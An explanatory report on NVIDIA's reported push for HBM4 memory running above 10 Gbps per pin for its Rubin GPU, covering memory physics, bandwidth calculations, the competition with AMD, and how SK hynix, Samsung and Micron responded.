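# NVIDIA's push for HBM4 pin speeds above 10 Gbps for Vera Rubin

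## What is HBM4 pin speed, and why does it matter for an AI chip?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of chips stacked on top of one another, right beside the processor. HBM4 is the 2026 generation. Its pin speed is the rate at which each data connection of a stack carries bits, in gigabits per second (Gbps), and the published standard goes up to 8 Gbps. In 2025 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI processors, reportedly asked its three HBM suppliers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, for more than 10 Gbps for Rubin, the graphics processing unit (GPU) that succeeds its Blackwell chips. The bandwidth that NVIDIA now publishes for Rubin implies a pin speed of about 9.4 Gbps.

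Even a small change in pin speed, such as two extra gigabits per second, matters because it applies to every data connection at once. NVIDIA designed Rubin with eight HBM4 stacks, each with 2,048 data connections, for a total of 16,384.

### How a stack connects to a GPU

Most of a stack is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. A 36 GB stack, the size NVIDIA chose for Rubin, has twelve 3 GB DRAM dies (a die is a single piece of silicon) on top of a base die, which holds logic circuits. According to *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026), vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) link the DRAM dies to the base die, and the stack sits next to the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. A block of circuits called a PHY sends and receives the electrical signals at each end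 of that wiring.

When the GPU needs a piece of data, its memory controller sends a command across the interposer. The DRAM die that holds the data reads out the bits and sends them down the TSVs to the base die, which drives them onto the interposer wires. The PHY on the GPU's side reads each wire as a one or a zero billions of times a second. Pin speed is how fast each wire carries bits across the interposer. The "pin" is a microscopic solder bump under the base die.

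The interposer wires on the research chip in *Occamy* (2025), which used an older HBM generation, were only 2.5 micrometres wide and less than 4.9 millimetres long. HBM needs an interposer because its wiring is so dense. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a primer from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, note that even HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, needs over a thousand wires per stack, more than a circuit board or an ordinary package can accommodate. HBM traditionally got its bandwidth from having many wires, each running at a modest speed.

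The stacks also have to sit along the edge of the processor, where the GPU's other connections need space too. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* puts the limit at two stacks per 25 mm of edge, so a chip designer cannot keep adding stacks to get more bandwidth.

### From pin speed to bandwidth

Bandwidth is the total amount of data that moves per second. For one stack it follows from two numbers, with a division by eight because a byte has eight bits:

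stack bandwidth (GB/s) = number of data pins × pin speed (Gbps) / 8

At 8 Gbps, an HBM4 stack's 2,048 pins give 2,048 GB/s, or about 2.05 TB/s, and eight stacks give a GPU 16.4 TB/s. At 10 Gbps, the same pins give 2.56 TB/s per stack and 20.5 TB/s per GPU. Each additional gigabit per second per pin adds roughly 2 TB/s to a GPU with eight stacks. These are peak figures, and actual bandwidth is somewhat lower, partly because DRAM has to pause regularly to restore the charge that leaks from its cells.

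| Memory | Data pins per stack | Pin speed | Per stack | Eight stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 Gbps | 0.82 TB/s | 6.6 TB/s |
| HBM3E, fastest | 1,024 | 9.8 Gbps | 1.25 TB/s | 10.0 TB/s |
| HBM4 at the standard's limit | 2,048 | 8 Gbps | 2.05 TB/s | 16.4 TB/s |
| HBM4 at 10 Gbps | 2,048 | 10 Gbps | 2.56 TB/s | 20.5 TB/s |

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives the pin counts and speeds of the three generations. From the first HBM in 2013 to HBM3E, the interface stayed at 1,024 pins, and bandwidth per stack grew because pin speed rose from 1 to 9.8 Gbps. HBM4 doubled the number of pins instead. Its standard pin speed is only a quarter higher than HBM3's and is lower than that of the fastest HBM3E. In 2025, 10 Gbps was therefore close to existing HBM pin speeds, and NVIDIA's request was new because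 it called for that speed on twice as many pins.

### What the standard fixes

JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, published the HBM4 standard, JESD270-4, in April 2025. It sets a 2,048-bit interface with speeds of up to 8 Gbps and divides each stack into 32 independent channels, twice as many as HBM3. Stacks may be 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies high, with 24 or 32 gigabits per die, which allows up to 64 GB per stack. Manufacturers can trade power for performance by choosing a VDDQ supply voltage of 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 or 0.9 V and a VDDC supply voltage of 1.0 or 1.05 V. Flaherty explains in *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost* that VDDQ feeds the output buffers that drive the data wires and VDDC feeds the core.

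JEDEC raised the limit to 8 Gbps late in the standard's development. In July 2024 its members had reached initial agreement only on speed bins up to 6.4 Gbps and were still discussing higher ones. Manufacturers sort finished parts into these bins by the highest speed at which they run reliably. NVIDIA took part in this work. Barry Wagner, a director of technical marketing at NVIDIA, chaired JEDEC's HBM subcommittee when the standard came out.

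Such a standard is meant to ensure that memory from different makers works with the same processor, but customers can still order faster memory and suppliers can still sell it. Samsung (2026) announced in February 2026 that it was mass-producing HBM4 with a consistent speed of 11.7 Gbps, 46% above the standard's 8 Gbps.

The GPU's PHY and the interposer also have to keep up with the memory, because the slowest part sets the speed of the link. Semiconductor Engineering's *Early HBM4 Validation Points The Way For Next Generation AI And HPC* describes a test chip from the design company Synopsys that was limited by its memory. The chip ran reliably at 9.2 Gbps, the maximum of the HBM4 parts attached to it, although Synopsys had designed its own circuits to run faster.

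### Why generating text depends on memory

A large language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, and the GPU's arithmetic units usually limit the speed. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) again at every step.

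Decode for a single user takes only one to two operations for each byte the chip reads, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. By their figures, NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 can do 2,250 trillion operations per second and read 8 TB/s, or about 280 operations per byte. When it decodes for one user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity therefore sits idle while it waits for memory. Patel and Singh derive from this that the number of tokens per second cannot exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights.

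A model with 200 GB of weights would fit in the memory of one Rubin GPU. At 16.4 TB/s, reading the weights once takes about 12.2 milliseconds, so the GPU can produce at most 82 tokens per second for one user. At 20.5 TB/s, it takes 9.8 milliseconds, and the limit rises to 102 tokens per second. This 25% gain matches the increase in pin speed, and extra computing power could not have provided it.

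The GPU also has to read the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation. For Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of about 43 GB at 128,000 tokens. With that cache added to the example, a step takes 14.8 milliseconds at the standard speed and 11.9 at 10 Gbps, so the faster pins still cut the time by about 20%.

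The picture changes when a GPU serves many users together. It can read each weight once and use it for the whole batch, so the arithmetic grows while the weight traffic does not. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from NVIDIA's own research group, express this as a formula:

time per step = max(compute time, memory time) + exposed latency

Memory time is the size of the weights plus all the users' caches, divided by the memory bandwidth. Exposed latency is mostly time that chips spend waiting for one another. Faster memory doesn't help once compute time exceeds memory time, which is normal in prefill and with large enough batches. With 32 users, Davies and colleagues found about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. The hypothetical HBM4 chip in their study would need 125 before arithmetic became the limit, so memory would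 still limit both models.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. Batching helps such models less than one might expect, because different users' tokens use different experts and the GPU has to read all of those experts from memory. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) reports measurements of the open model GPT-OSS-120B running on an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU. The GPU's matrix units stayed below 16% utilisation until each expert had a fairly large batch of tokens.

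The simple ceiling can also be too optimistic when memory is the main bottleneck. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a single user. In the main test case, a small L4 GPU with slow memory reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows, while an H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, reached only 27%. Part of the loss came from launching each small program on the GPU. When Chen removed most of that overhead, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. Faster memory does not shorten these delays. If each step in the 200 GB example also had a fixed delay of 3 milliseconds, 10 Gbps memory would raise output by about 19% instead of 25%.

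### Why a faster pin is harder to make

At 8 Gbps, each bit occupies its wire for 125 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), compared with 100 at 10 Gbps and 77 at 13 Gbps. In that time, the voltage has to change, settle and stay clear enough for the receiver to read it. Small timing errors, known as jitter, do not automatically shrink when the bit time does. Jitter of 40 picoseconds takes up 32% of the bit time at 8 Gbps and 40% at 10 Gbps.

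Much of the jitter comes from crosstalk, the disturbance that a changing signal causes in the wires next to it. HBM4 makes this worse even at the same speed, because it fits twice as many wires as HBM3E along the same length of chip edge. A 2025 engineering study summarised in Signal Integrity Journal found that conventional interposer layouts perform poorly above 7.2 Gbps for this reason. A new arrangement of shielding between the wires raised the limit to 9.8 Gbps. Reaching 12.8 Gbps also required equalisation, extra circuits in the receiver that undo some of the distortion. On this evidence, speeds above 10 Gbps are feasible but require changes on the GPU's side of the link as well as in the memory.

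Timing is also difficult inside the stack, because signals from the top die travel further than signals from the bottom one and no two dies are exactly alike. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, describe a Samsung design that measures these timing differences at start-up and corrects them separately for each channel. This correction alone raised the data rate from 7.8 to 9.4 Gbps.

Power also travels up the stack through TSVs, and some voltage is lost on the way. The loss grows when the dies draw more current, and transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, just when the timing has become tighter. A manufacturer can compensate by raising the supply voltage. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung's part reached 11 Gbps with less than 1 V on the core and needed more than that for 13 Gbps.

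Higher voltage is a remedy that takes a lot of power, because a circuit's switching power rises in proportion to the frequency and to the square of the voltage. Going from 8 to 10 Gbps raises switching power by 25%, or by 38% if the voltage also has to rise from 1.00 to 1.05 V. Yogananda and Li use 0.9 picojoules per bit for the interface between stack and GPU. If the energy per bit does not rise with speed, the interface uses 14.7 W per stack at 8 Gbps and 18.4 W at 10 Gbps at full traffic. That adds about 30 W for a GPU with eight stacks. For comparison, Ma and Patterson put a whole HBM4 stack at roughly 40 W at 6.4 Gbps.

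All of this power turns into heat. DRAM capacitors leak faster when hot, so the memory has to refresh them more often, and it cannot deliver data from cells while it refreshes them. In Yogananda and Li's model, the refresh rate doubles at 85 °C and the operating limit is 95 °C. They assume that the base die gives off half of the interface's heat and that each extra watt there warms the hottest DRAM die of a 16-high stack by 2.33 °C. On those assumptions, going from 8 to 10 Gbps warms that die by about 4 °C, not counting any extra heat from the DRAM dies themselves.

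A better base die eases several of these problems. Makers of earlier HBM generations mostly built the base die with the same process as the DRAM, which suits capacitors better than fast logic. For HBM4, most suppliers are moving to logic processes, whose transistors switch faster at lower voltage, though the three companies made different choices. Even with a good design, finished stacks vary. All 2,048 data pins have to work at the speed the customer orders, so a single slow connection can push a stack into a lower speed bin. Fewer stacks pass at higher required speeds.

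## What did NVIDIA ask for, when, and why?

Between March 2025 and January 2026, NVIDIA raised the advertised memory bandwidth of each Rubin GPU from 13 to 22 TB/s. It kept the same eight memory stacks, so the whole increase had to come from faster pins. The bandwidth figures are NVIDIA's own, but the pin speeds it reportedly asked suppliers for (9, 10 and more than 11 Gbps) come from analysts and from press reports with unnamed sources.

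### The bandwidth NVIDIA advertised

NVIDIA announced 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin at GTC, its developer conference, in March 2025. That is about 6.3 Gbps for each of the 16,384 data pins. *Another Giant Leap*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), gives the memory's speed bin as 6.4 Gbps. Both figures are below the 8 Gbps limit in the standard JEDEC published a month later. Memory running at that limit would have given Rubin 16.4 TB/s, and only the increase beyond that required anything unusual from the suppliers.

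According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA confirmed at a September 2025 keynote that Rubin's bandwidth had risen to 20.5 TB/s, or 10 Gbps per pin. The keynote also introduced Rubin CPX, a companion chip for prefill that uses cheaper memory. Patel and colleagues give a total bandwidth of 1.7 petabytes per second (PB/s, thousands of TB/s) for a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 144 CPX chips of 2 TB/s each. At the old 13 TB/s per GPU, the same rack would have reached 1.2 PB/s.

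At CES in January 2026, NVIDIA advertised memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s per GPU and 1.6 PB/s for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026). With eight stacks per GPU, 22 TB/s is about 10.7 Gbps per pin. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, also from SemiAnalysis, give 10.8 Gbps, and rounding explains the difference. NVIDIA was still testing the chip in its own labs at the time, and Chu and colleagues treat 22 TB/s as a target. They thought the first shipments would probably be closer to 20 TB/s because the memory suppliers were struggling to meet NVIDIA's requirements.

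### The reported request for 10 Gbps

The most detailed account of the request comes from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan. *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025), dated 18 September, reported that NVIDIA had recently pressed the makers of key Vera Rubin components for better specifications, including HBM4 at 10 Gbps per pin from the memory makers. TrendForce linked this to AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in AI GPUs, which was preparing to launch its Helios rack system, with MI450 series GPUs, in 2026.

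TrendForce was unsure whether the suppliers could deliver. It thought NVIDIA cared most about getting enough memory. If the faster parts were too scarce, expensive or power-hungry, NVIDIA might abandon the upgrade or split the platform into versions with different grades of memory from different suppliers. It might also extend qualification after approving the first supplier, to give the others more time. TrendForce expected these choices to affect how quickly Vera Rubin production could grow.

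The firm had already named AMD as the reason two days earlier, in the public summary of its *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025). The summary said suppliers could adjust their products in September and October. That left them little time to finish sampling, qualification and mass production before the middle of 2026, when NVIDIA planned to start packaging Rubin and assembling servers.

Korean newspapers reported the request in the same period. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily wrote in *Three Companies Compete for Nvidia’s Favor* that NVIDIA had asked all three makers to raise pin speeds from 9 to 10 Gbps. It cited only earlier, unspecified reports. The 9 Gbps starting point is new information because it implies an earlier target that was already above the standard and matches none of the three bandwidth figures.

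NVIDIA asked for pin speeds above 10 Gbps in the middle of the year, according to a Seoul Economic Daily report summarized in TrendForce's *HBM4 Race Heats Up* (2025). The summary comes from TrendForce's news service, which relays stories from other outlets and works separately from the firm's analysts, so its articles do not independently confirm the analysts' findings. In Taiwan, Fan and Strom reported for DIGITIMES that NVIDIA was raising its performance threshold (*Samsung gains edge as Micron falters on Nvidia's HBM4 demands*). They cited Korean industry analysts for their comparison of the suppliers.

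These accounts agree on about 10 Gbps, but they may share sources, since outlets can easily repeat each other's stories from unnamed insiders. The advertised bandwidth of 20.5 TB/s is better evidence, because planning for it with eight stacks meant NVIDIA expected to buy memory that runs at 10 Gbps.

### One request or several?

On 8 January 2026, TrendForce reported in *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* that NVIDIA had raised the requirement to more than 11 Gbps in the third quarter of 2025, and that all three suppliers had to modify their designs and submit new samples. TrendForce's earlier note about 10 Gbps dates from the same quarter, and the analysts did not explain the difference between the two figures.

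NVIDIA may have raised its target in steps, from 9 to 10 and then to more than 11 Gbps. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) summarises a post on X in which SemiAnalysis said NVIDIA first asked for 9 Gbps and later for 10 to 11. The advertised bandwidth also rose twice after March 2025.

Alternatively, NVIDIA may have made a single request in which 10 Gbps was the speed at which it meant to run the memory and 11 Gbps was the speed suppliers had to demonstrate in testing. The increase at CES would then mean that NVIDIA had decided to use more of the margin it had asked for.

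In late September 2025, Micron told investors that it had shipped samples running above 11 Gbps, according to TrendForce's *Micron Counters HBM4 Speed Doubts with 11+ Gbps* (2025). Micron must have designed those samples months earlier, so they show that it thought the speed attainable but don't prove that NVIDIA had already asked for it. Two analysis firms gave rising figures over time, which suggests that NVIDIA raised its request in several steps. The evidence is not precise enough to show whether the step to 11 Gbps came before or after 18 September.

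In response to TrendForce's January note, an NVIDIA spokesperson said its memory partners were on track for production shipments as originally planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia refutes reports of HBM4 mass production delay*. The quoted statement contradicts TrendForce on timing but does not settle the pin speed.

The table converts each figure to its equivalent for a GPU with eight stacks.

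| Period | Figure | Equivalent with eight stacks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s advertised | 6.3 Gbps | NVIDIA |
| By September 2025 | 9 Gbps requested | 18.4 TB/s | SemiAnalysis; press without named sources |
| Mid-2025 | Over 10 Gbps requested | Over 20.5 TB/s | Korean press |
| September 2025 | 10 Gbps requested | 20.5 TB/s | TrendForce's analysts |
| September 2025 | 20.5 TB/s confirmed | 10.0 Gbps | NVIDIA keynote, according to SemiAnalysis |
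| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 11 Gbps required | Over 22.5 TB/s | TrendForce's analysts, in January 2026 |
| January 2026 | 22 TB/s advertised | 10.7 Gbps | NVIDIA |

### Why a buyer asks for more speed than it uses

NVIDIA could require HBM4 to reach more than 11 Gbps and still run it at 10.7 Gbps. Chip buyers normally want some margin, because a part that barely passes a test may fail later, when it is hotter, older or receiving a slightly lower voltage. At 10.7 Gbps, each bit lasts about 93 picoseconds. A stack that passes at 11 Gbps can handle bits as short as 91 picoseconds, which leaves just over 2 picoseconds of margin, while one that passes at 11.7 Gbps can handle 85 and has almost 8 to spare.

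The margin matters more because each GPU has eight stacks, and all of them must run reliably at the chosen speed. If 95% of stacks did so and failures were independent, only 66% of GPUs would have eight good stacks (0.95 to the eighth power). When a bad stack is found after assembly, the manufacturer can lose the processor and the seven good stacks too, which is a reason to test each stack more strictly beforehand.

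NVIDIA may also have asked for more speed than it would ultimately require. In February 2026, the Asia Business Daily article *"Samsung Is More Expensive"...Nvidia Activates Two-Track HBM4 Strategy* reported that NVIDIA had asked for 11.7 Gbps-class memory. The newspaper's unnamed industry sources expected NVIDIA to buy two speed bins, one at 11.7 Gbps or more and one in the 10 Gbps range, because the top bin alone could not supply enough memory for Rubin. TrendForce had described a similar split as a possibility five months earlier.

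However, buying two bins does not guarantee the advertised bandwidth. A GPU needs all eight stacks at 10.7 Gbps to reach 22 TB/s. Parts running at exactly 10 Gbps would bring it back to 20.5 TB/s, so the bandwidth depends on where in the "10 Gbps range" the second bin lies.

### The comparison with AMD

AMD gets similar bandwidth from slower memory by using more of it. Its MI455X, a GPU in the MI450 series, has 19.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to TweakTown. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* lists AMD's new accelerators with up to 432 GB of HBM4 per GPU. If each stack holds 36 GB, that is twelve stacks with 24,576 data pins in total, and each pin needs to run at only 6.4 Gbps to reach 19.6 TB/s. SemiAnalysis gave the same speed bin for Rubin's original specification.

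| GPU | Stacks | Data pins | Pin speed | Bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, March 2025 | 8 | 16,384 | 6.3 Gbps | 13 TB/s |
| AMD MI455X | 12 | 24,576 | 6.4 Gbps | 19.6 TB/s |
| Rubin, January 2026 | 8 | 16,384 | 10.7 Gbps | 22 TB/s |

TweakTown attributes the difference to "8-Hi" and "12-Hi" stacks, meaning stacks of 8 and 12 DRAM dies, but 8 and 12 fit the number of stacks per GPU. NVIDIA's stacks are also twelve dies high. TrendForce's *SK hynix May Secure NVIDIA HBM4 Deal by Sep* (2025) relays a Chosun Biz report that SK hynix and Micron were about to send NVIDIA final 12-high samples.

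AMD's approach requires 50% more memory per GPU and a larger package. At Electronic Design's limit of two stacks per 25 mm, twelve stacks take up 150 mm of processor edge, compared with 100 mm for eight. But the extra stacks let AMD buy memory that runs well within the standard. NVIDIA would have had to redesign Rubin's package to add stacks, which was hardly practical a year before launch, so pin speed was the one variable it could still change.

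The reported targets closely fit an effort to compete with AMD on memory bandwidth. At the standard's 8 Gbps, Rubin would have had 16% less bandwidth than the MI455X. At 9 Gbps it would still have been 6% behind, and it needed about 9.6 Gbps to match. The 10 Gbps target would have put it 5% ahead, and the 22 TB/s advertised at CES made the lead 12%. Chu and colleagues say NVIDIA asked for much faster pins to catch up with the MI450's bandwidth.

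TrendForce and SemiAnalysis both give this explanation, but neither attributes it to anyone at NVIDIA. The many articles about NVIDIA "feeling the heat" from AMD mostly repeat SemiAnalysis, so they add little. Faster pins also didn't address AMD's other advantage, memory capacity, since Rubin stayed at 288 GB. In *At CES, NVIDIA Rubin and AMD “Helios” Made Memory the Future*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Burke (2026) singles out memory capacity per GPU as Helios's strength because it leaves more room for key-value caches.

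### Would NVIDIA have wanted the bandwidth anyway?

NVIDIA was asking for better memory well before the reported request. In November 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AI "still requires higher-performance memory", according to Fortune's *Nvidia wants South Korea’s SK hynix to work faster* (2024). The head of SK Group, SK hynix's parent, said at the time that Huang had asked for HBM4 to be delivered six months early, a request that did not concern pin speed.

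The chip company Marvell told EE Times that NVIDIA plans to double memory bandwidth and capacity with each generation, according to TrendForce's *HBM Evolution Outpaces JEDEC Standards* (2025). Doubling Blackwell's 8 TB/s would take 16 TB/s, or 7.8 Gbps per pin with eight stacks, which ordinary HBM4 could have provided. Such a plan could explain why NVIDIA moved on from 13 TB/s, but it doesn't explain 20.5 or 22 TB/s. It also doesn't match Rubin's capacity, which is the same as that of the latest Blackwell GPUs.

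Rubin's computing power is better evidence that NVIDIA wanted the bandwidth for inference. Chu and colleagues give 10,000 trillion operations per second for Blackwell and 35,000 trillion for Rubin, both with 4-bit numbers. At 8 TB/s, Blackwell can therefore do 1,250 operations for each byte it reads. (Patel and Singh's figure of about 280 is lower because it refers to 16-bit numbers.) Rubin would have had about 2,690 operations per byte at 13 TB/s, so its arithmetic units would have spent even more time waiting for data during decode. At 22 TB/s the ratio falls to 1,590. Rubin would have needed 28 TB/s to match Blackwell's ratio, so NVIDIA had good reason to want more bandwidth whatever AMD did.

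The launch of Rubin CPX supports the same explanation. Patel and colleagues argue that prefill wastes expensive HBM and that a cheaper chip should do that work. If customers move prefill to other chips, their Rubin GPUs spend more of their time on decode, where memory speed matters most. NVIDIA presented this split at the same keynote as the 20.5 TB/s figure.

The inference motive explains the timing less well, since NVIDIA already knew how decode works when it advertised 13 TB/s in March 2025. The final JEDEC standard can explain a rise to 16.4 TB/s in the following months, but not a request beyond that. NVIDIA may have asked for the higher speed partly because it knew suppliers could reach it. SK hynix announced in mid-September that its HBM4 ran at over 10 Gbps.

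Wccftech's *NVIDIA Is Feeling the Heat From AMD Instinct MI455X AI Chips* gives two motives, competition with AMD and the growing needs of AI agents. They are hard to separate because customers who run large models care about bandwidth and would notice if AMD's GPU had more. The demands of inference explain why NVIDIA wanted faster memory at all, but AMD's 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth is the best available explanation for why the standard's 8 Gbps was no longer enough in 2025.

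## How did SK hynix, Samsung and Micron respond, and at what cost?

All three memory makers have announced HBM4 running at more than 11 Gbps per pin, but they took different risks to reach that speed. Samsung used its newest manufacturing processes for both the memory dies and the base die, and had trouble making enough good chips. SK hynix and Micron kept memory dies they already knew how to make, and both reportedly had difficulty at the highest speed NVIDIA tested.

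The memory dies come from generations of DRAM manufacturing called 1a, 1b (1-beta at Micron) and 1c, each with smaller cells than the last.

| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base die process | N12, a 12 nm-class logic process | SF4, a 4 nm logic process | CMOS process of its own |
| Base die maker | TSMC | Samsung | Micron |
| Memory dies | 1b | 1c | 1-beta |
| Highest speed announced | 11.7 Gbps, January 2026 | 11.7 Gbps, up to 13, February 2026 | Over 11 Gbps, March 2026 |
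| Volume production, by its own account | From September 2025 | February 2026 | First quarter of 2026 |

### SK hynix

SK hynix sent customers samples of its 12-high HBM4 in March 2025, according to The Star's *SK Hynix says readying HBM4 production* (2025). In September it announced a finished product with speeds above 10 Gbps. RCR Wireless' *SK Hynix claims development of world's first HBM4 chip* reports that the company chose 1b DRAM and its established stacking method, MR-MUF, to reduce the risks of mass production. In MR-MUF, the manufacturer stacks all the dies, solders them together in a single heating step and fills the gaps with a moulding compound.

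The base die comes from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Ahmad and colleagues note that TSMC's N12 process costs less than Samsung's 4 nm process. But N12 transistors are larger than 4 nm ones and generally need more power to switch at the same speed. In September 2025, TrendForce thought SK hynix and Micron would have to adjust both wafer manufacturing and assembly to catch up with Samsung's base die.

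At CES in January 2026, SK hynix showed HBM4 at 11.7 Gbps. TweakTown's *SK hynix showcases next-gen 48GB HBM4 at 11.7Gbps* attributes this speed to a 16-high stack that was still in development. But the article also gives that stack a bandwidth of 2 TB/s, which corresponds to about 8 Gbps, while 11.7 Gbps would give 3.0 TB/s, so the faster speed may belong to the 12-high version. The demonstration does not show that SK hynix could ship large volumes at that speed.

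The reports on qualification seem to conflict. In late January, SK hynix president Hyunjong Song told investors that since setting up mass production in September, the company had been making the volumes its customers requested. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Asked for Faster Delivery... Samsung Was Already Ready* reported, citing unnamed industry sources, that SK hynix had passed NVIDIA's tests and would begin large shipments in February.

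In March, however, the Korean newspaper Hankyung reported that NVIDIA was testing HBM4 in two tiers, at 10 and 11 Gbps, and that SK hynix was still optimising its product for 11 Gbps. That story, relayed in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Tapped as NVIDIA Rubin HBM4 Suppliers* (2026), also rests on unnamed sources. Both accounts can be true if SK hynix had passed at 10 Gbps but not yet at 11. TweakTown's *SK hynix makes 'significant' progress in NVIDIA's extensive HBM4 tests* also describes the tested parts as 10 Gbps memory. By August 2026 the 12-high stack was in mass production and customers were testing the 16-high one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

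### Samsung

Samsung skipped the 1b DRAM generation for HBM, moving from 1a in HBM3E to 1c in HBM4. Its HBM4 also uses a 4 nm base die from its own foundry. ServeTheHome reports that at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, Samsung named the number and spacing of the TSVs and the speed of the PHY in the base die among the limits on HBM bandwidth, and its design addresses both.

Ahmad and colleagues report that the new base die let Samsung lower the supply voltage for the data wires from 1.1 V in HBM3E to 0.75 V. Switching energy scales with the square of the voltage, so this should cut the energy of each signal change by about 54%, all else being equal. The smaller cells of 1c DRAM also free space on each memory die, which Samsung used to fit four times as many TSVs. The extra TSVs give signals inside the stack more timing margin. Samsung also adjusts a small voltage under the transistors of each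 die, a technique called adaptive body bias, to even out manufacturing differences.

The base die also has room for a programmable test engine. The engine can send the memory the same commands a real processor would, at full speed, whereas HBM3E's test circuits could run only a few fixed patterns. Engineers can therefore find weak stacks before mounting them beside an expensive GPU.

These choices raised Samsung's costs and delayed its production. Ahmad and colleagues judge that its 4 nm base die is more expensive than its rivals' versions, even if Samsung's foundry gives its memory division a discount. They also estimate that only about half of the 1c dies Samsung made in 2025 were good. In *Samsung delays HBM4 rollout to 2026 due to yield challenges*, Fan and Wang relayed a Korean report that Samsung had postponed mass production from the second half of 2025 while it worked on a DRAM redesign.

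Samsung announced on 12 February 2026 that it had started mass production of HBM4 and shipped commercial products "without any additional redesigns". A month earlier, TrendForce had reported that all three suppliers were modifying their designs and had resubmitted samples. Samsung may have meant only that it needed no further changes after its earlier DRAM redesign, or it may have considered its adjustments too small to call a redesign.

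Samsung describes 11.7 Gbps as a consistent speed and 13 Gbps as its HBM4's maximum. In measurements Samsung presented at ISSCC, the main conference for chip circuits, the memory ran at 11.8 Gbps with a core voltage of 1.05 V, the highest in the JEDEC standard. The advertised 11.7 Gbps is therefore close to the limit at that voltage, and 13 Gbps required a higher one. Hankyung reported in March that Samsung had "effectively passed" NVIDIA's tests at both 10 and 11 Gbps, which suggests a qualified speed of 11 Gbps, somewhat below the advertised one. Ahmad and colleagues rate Samsung's pin speed above its rivals' but say Samsung still trails SK hynix in reliability and stability.

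### Micron

Micron (2025) announced its first HBM4 samples in June, with 1-beta DRAM and more than 2.0 TB/s per stack. That is about 7.8 Gbps per pin, close to the JEDEC baseline. By late September, it was telling investors about samples above 11 Gbps. Micron makes the base die itself, which avoids paying for an outside foundry's logic process.

In February 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Micron's HBM4 samples had fallen short of the 11 Gbps NVIDIA required. According to SemiMedia's summary of the report (2026), the analysts blamed heat and speed problems on the design of the base die and Micron's slow move to newer processes. At a conference on 11 February, days after the report, Micron said that its HBM4 ran above 11 Gbps and that it had sold its whole HBM supply for the year. Wccftech's *The memory industry is at a turning point with HBM4* describes a redesign of the base die, with changes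 to its power wiring and PHY, and a new attempt at qualification in the second quarter.

On 16 March, Micron (2026) announced that it had begun volume shipments of HBM4 during the first quarter, with pin speeds above 11 Gbps and bandwidth above 2.8 TB/s per stack. Micron based the speed figure on its own tests and on a customer's "test vehicle", a trial chip that stands in for the finished processor. It described the memory as "designed for" Vera Rubin but did not announce that NVIDIA had qualified it, or say how much went to NVIDIA and at what speed.

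### How a higher threshold lowers yield

A stack can run only as fast as its slowest die. Suppose 98% of memory dies meet a required speed. If the maker stacked them untested, 78% of its 12-high stacks would have twelve good dies (0.98¹²). If a faster requirement cut the share to 95%, 54% of the stacks would pass. Makers reduce this loss by testing dies before stacking them, but some faults appear only when the dies share a power supply and heat one another.

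The next table shows the effect of the threshold on finished stacks. The numbers are invented.

| Highest reliable speed | Stacks out of 100 | Usable yield if the customer requires the bottom of this range |
|---|---|---|
| Defective at any speed | 20 | None |
| 8 to just under 10 Gbps | 20 | 80% |
| 10 to just under 11 Gbps | 25 | 60% |
| 11 Gbps or more | 35 | 35% |

The factory does the same work whichever speed the customer requires, but only 35 of every 100 stacks are usable at 11 Gbps, compared with 80 at 8 Gbps. Each usable stack therefore costs 2.3 times as much to make at 11 Gbps. If the customer also buys a 10 Gbps grade, the maker can sell another 25 stacks, which brings its yield back to 60%.

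A maker can get some of the slower stacks to run at the required speed by raising their voltage, so the power limit also affects yield. Going from 1.00 to 1.05 V increases switching power by about 10% at the same speed. A buyer that doesn't allow the extra power will reject stacks that another buyer would accept.

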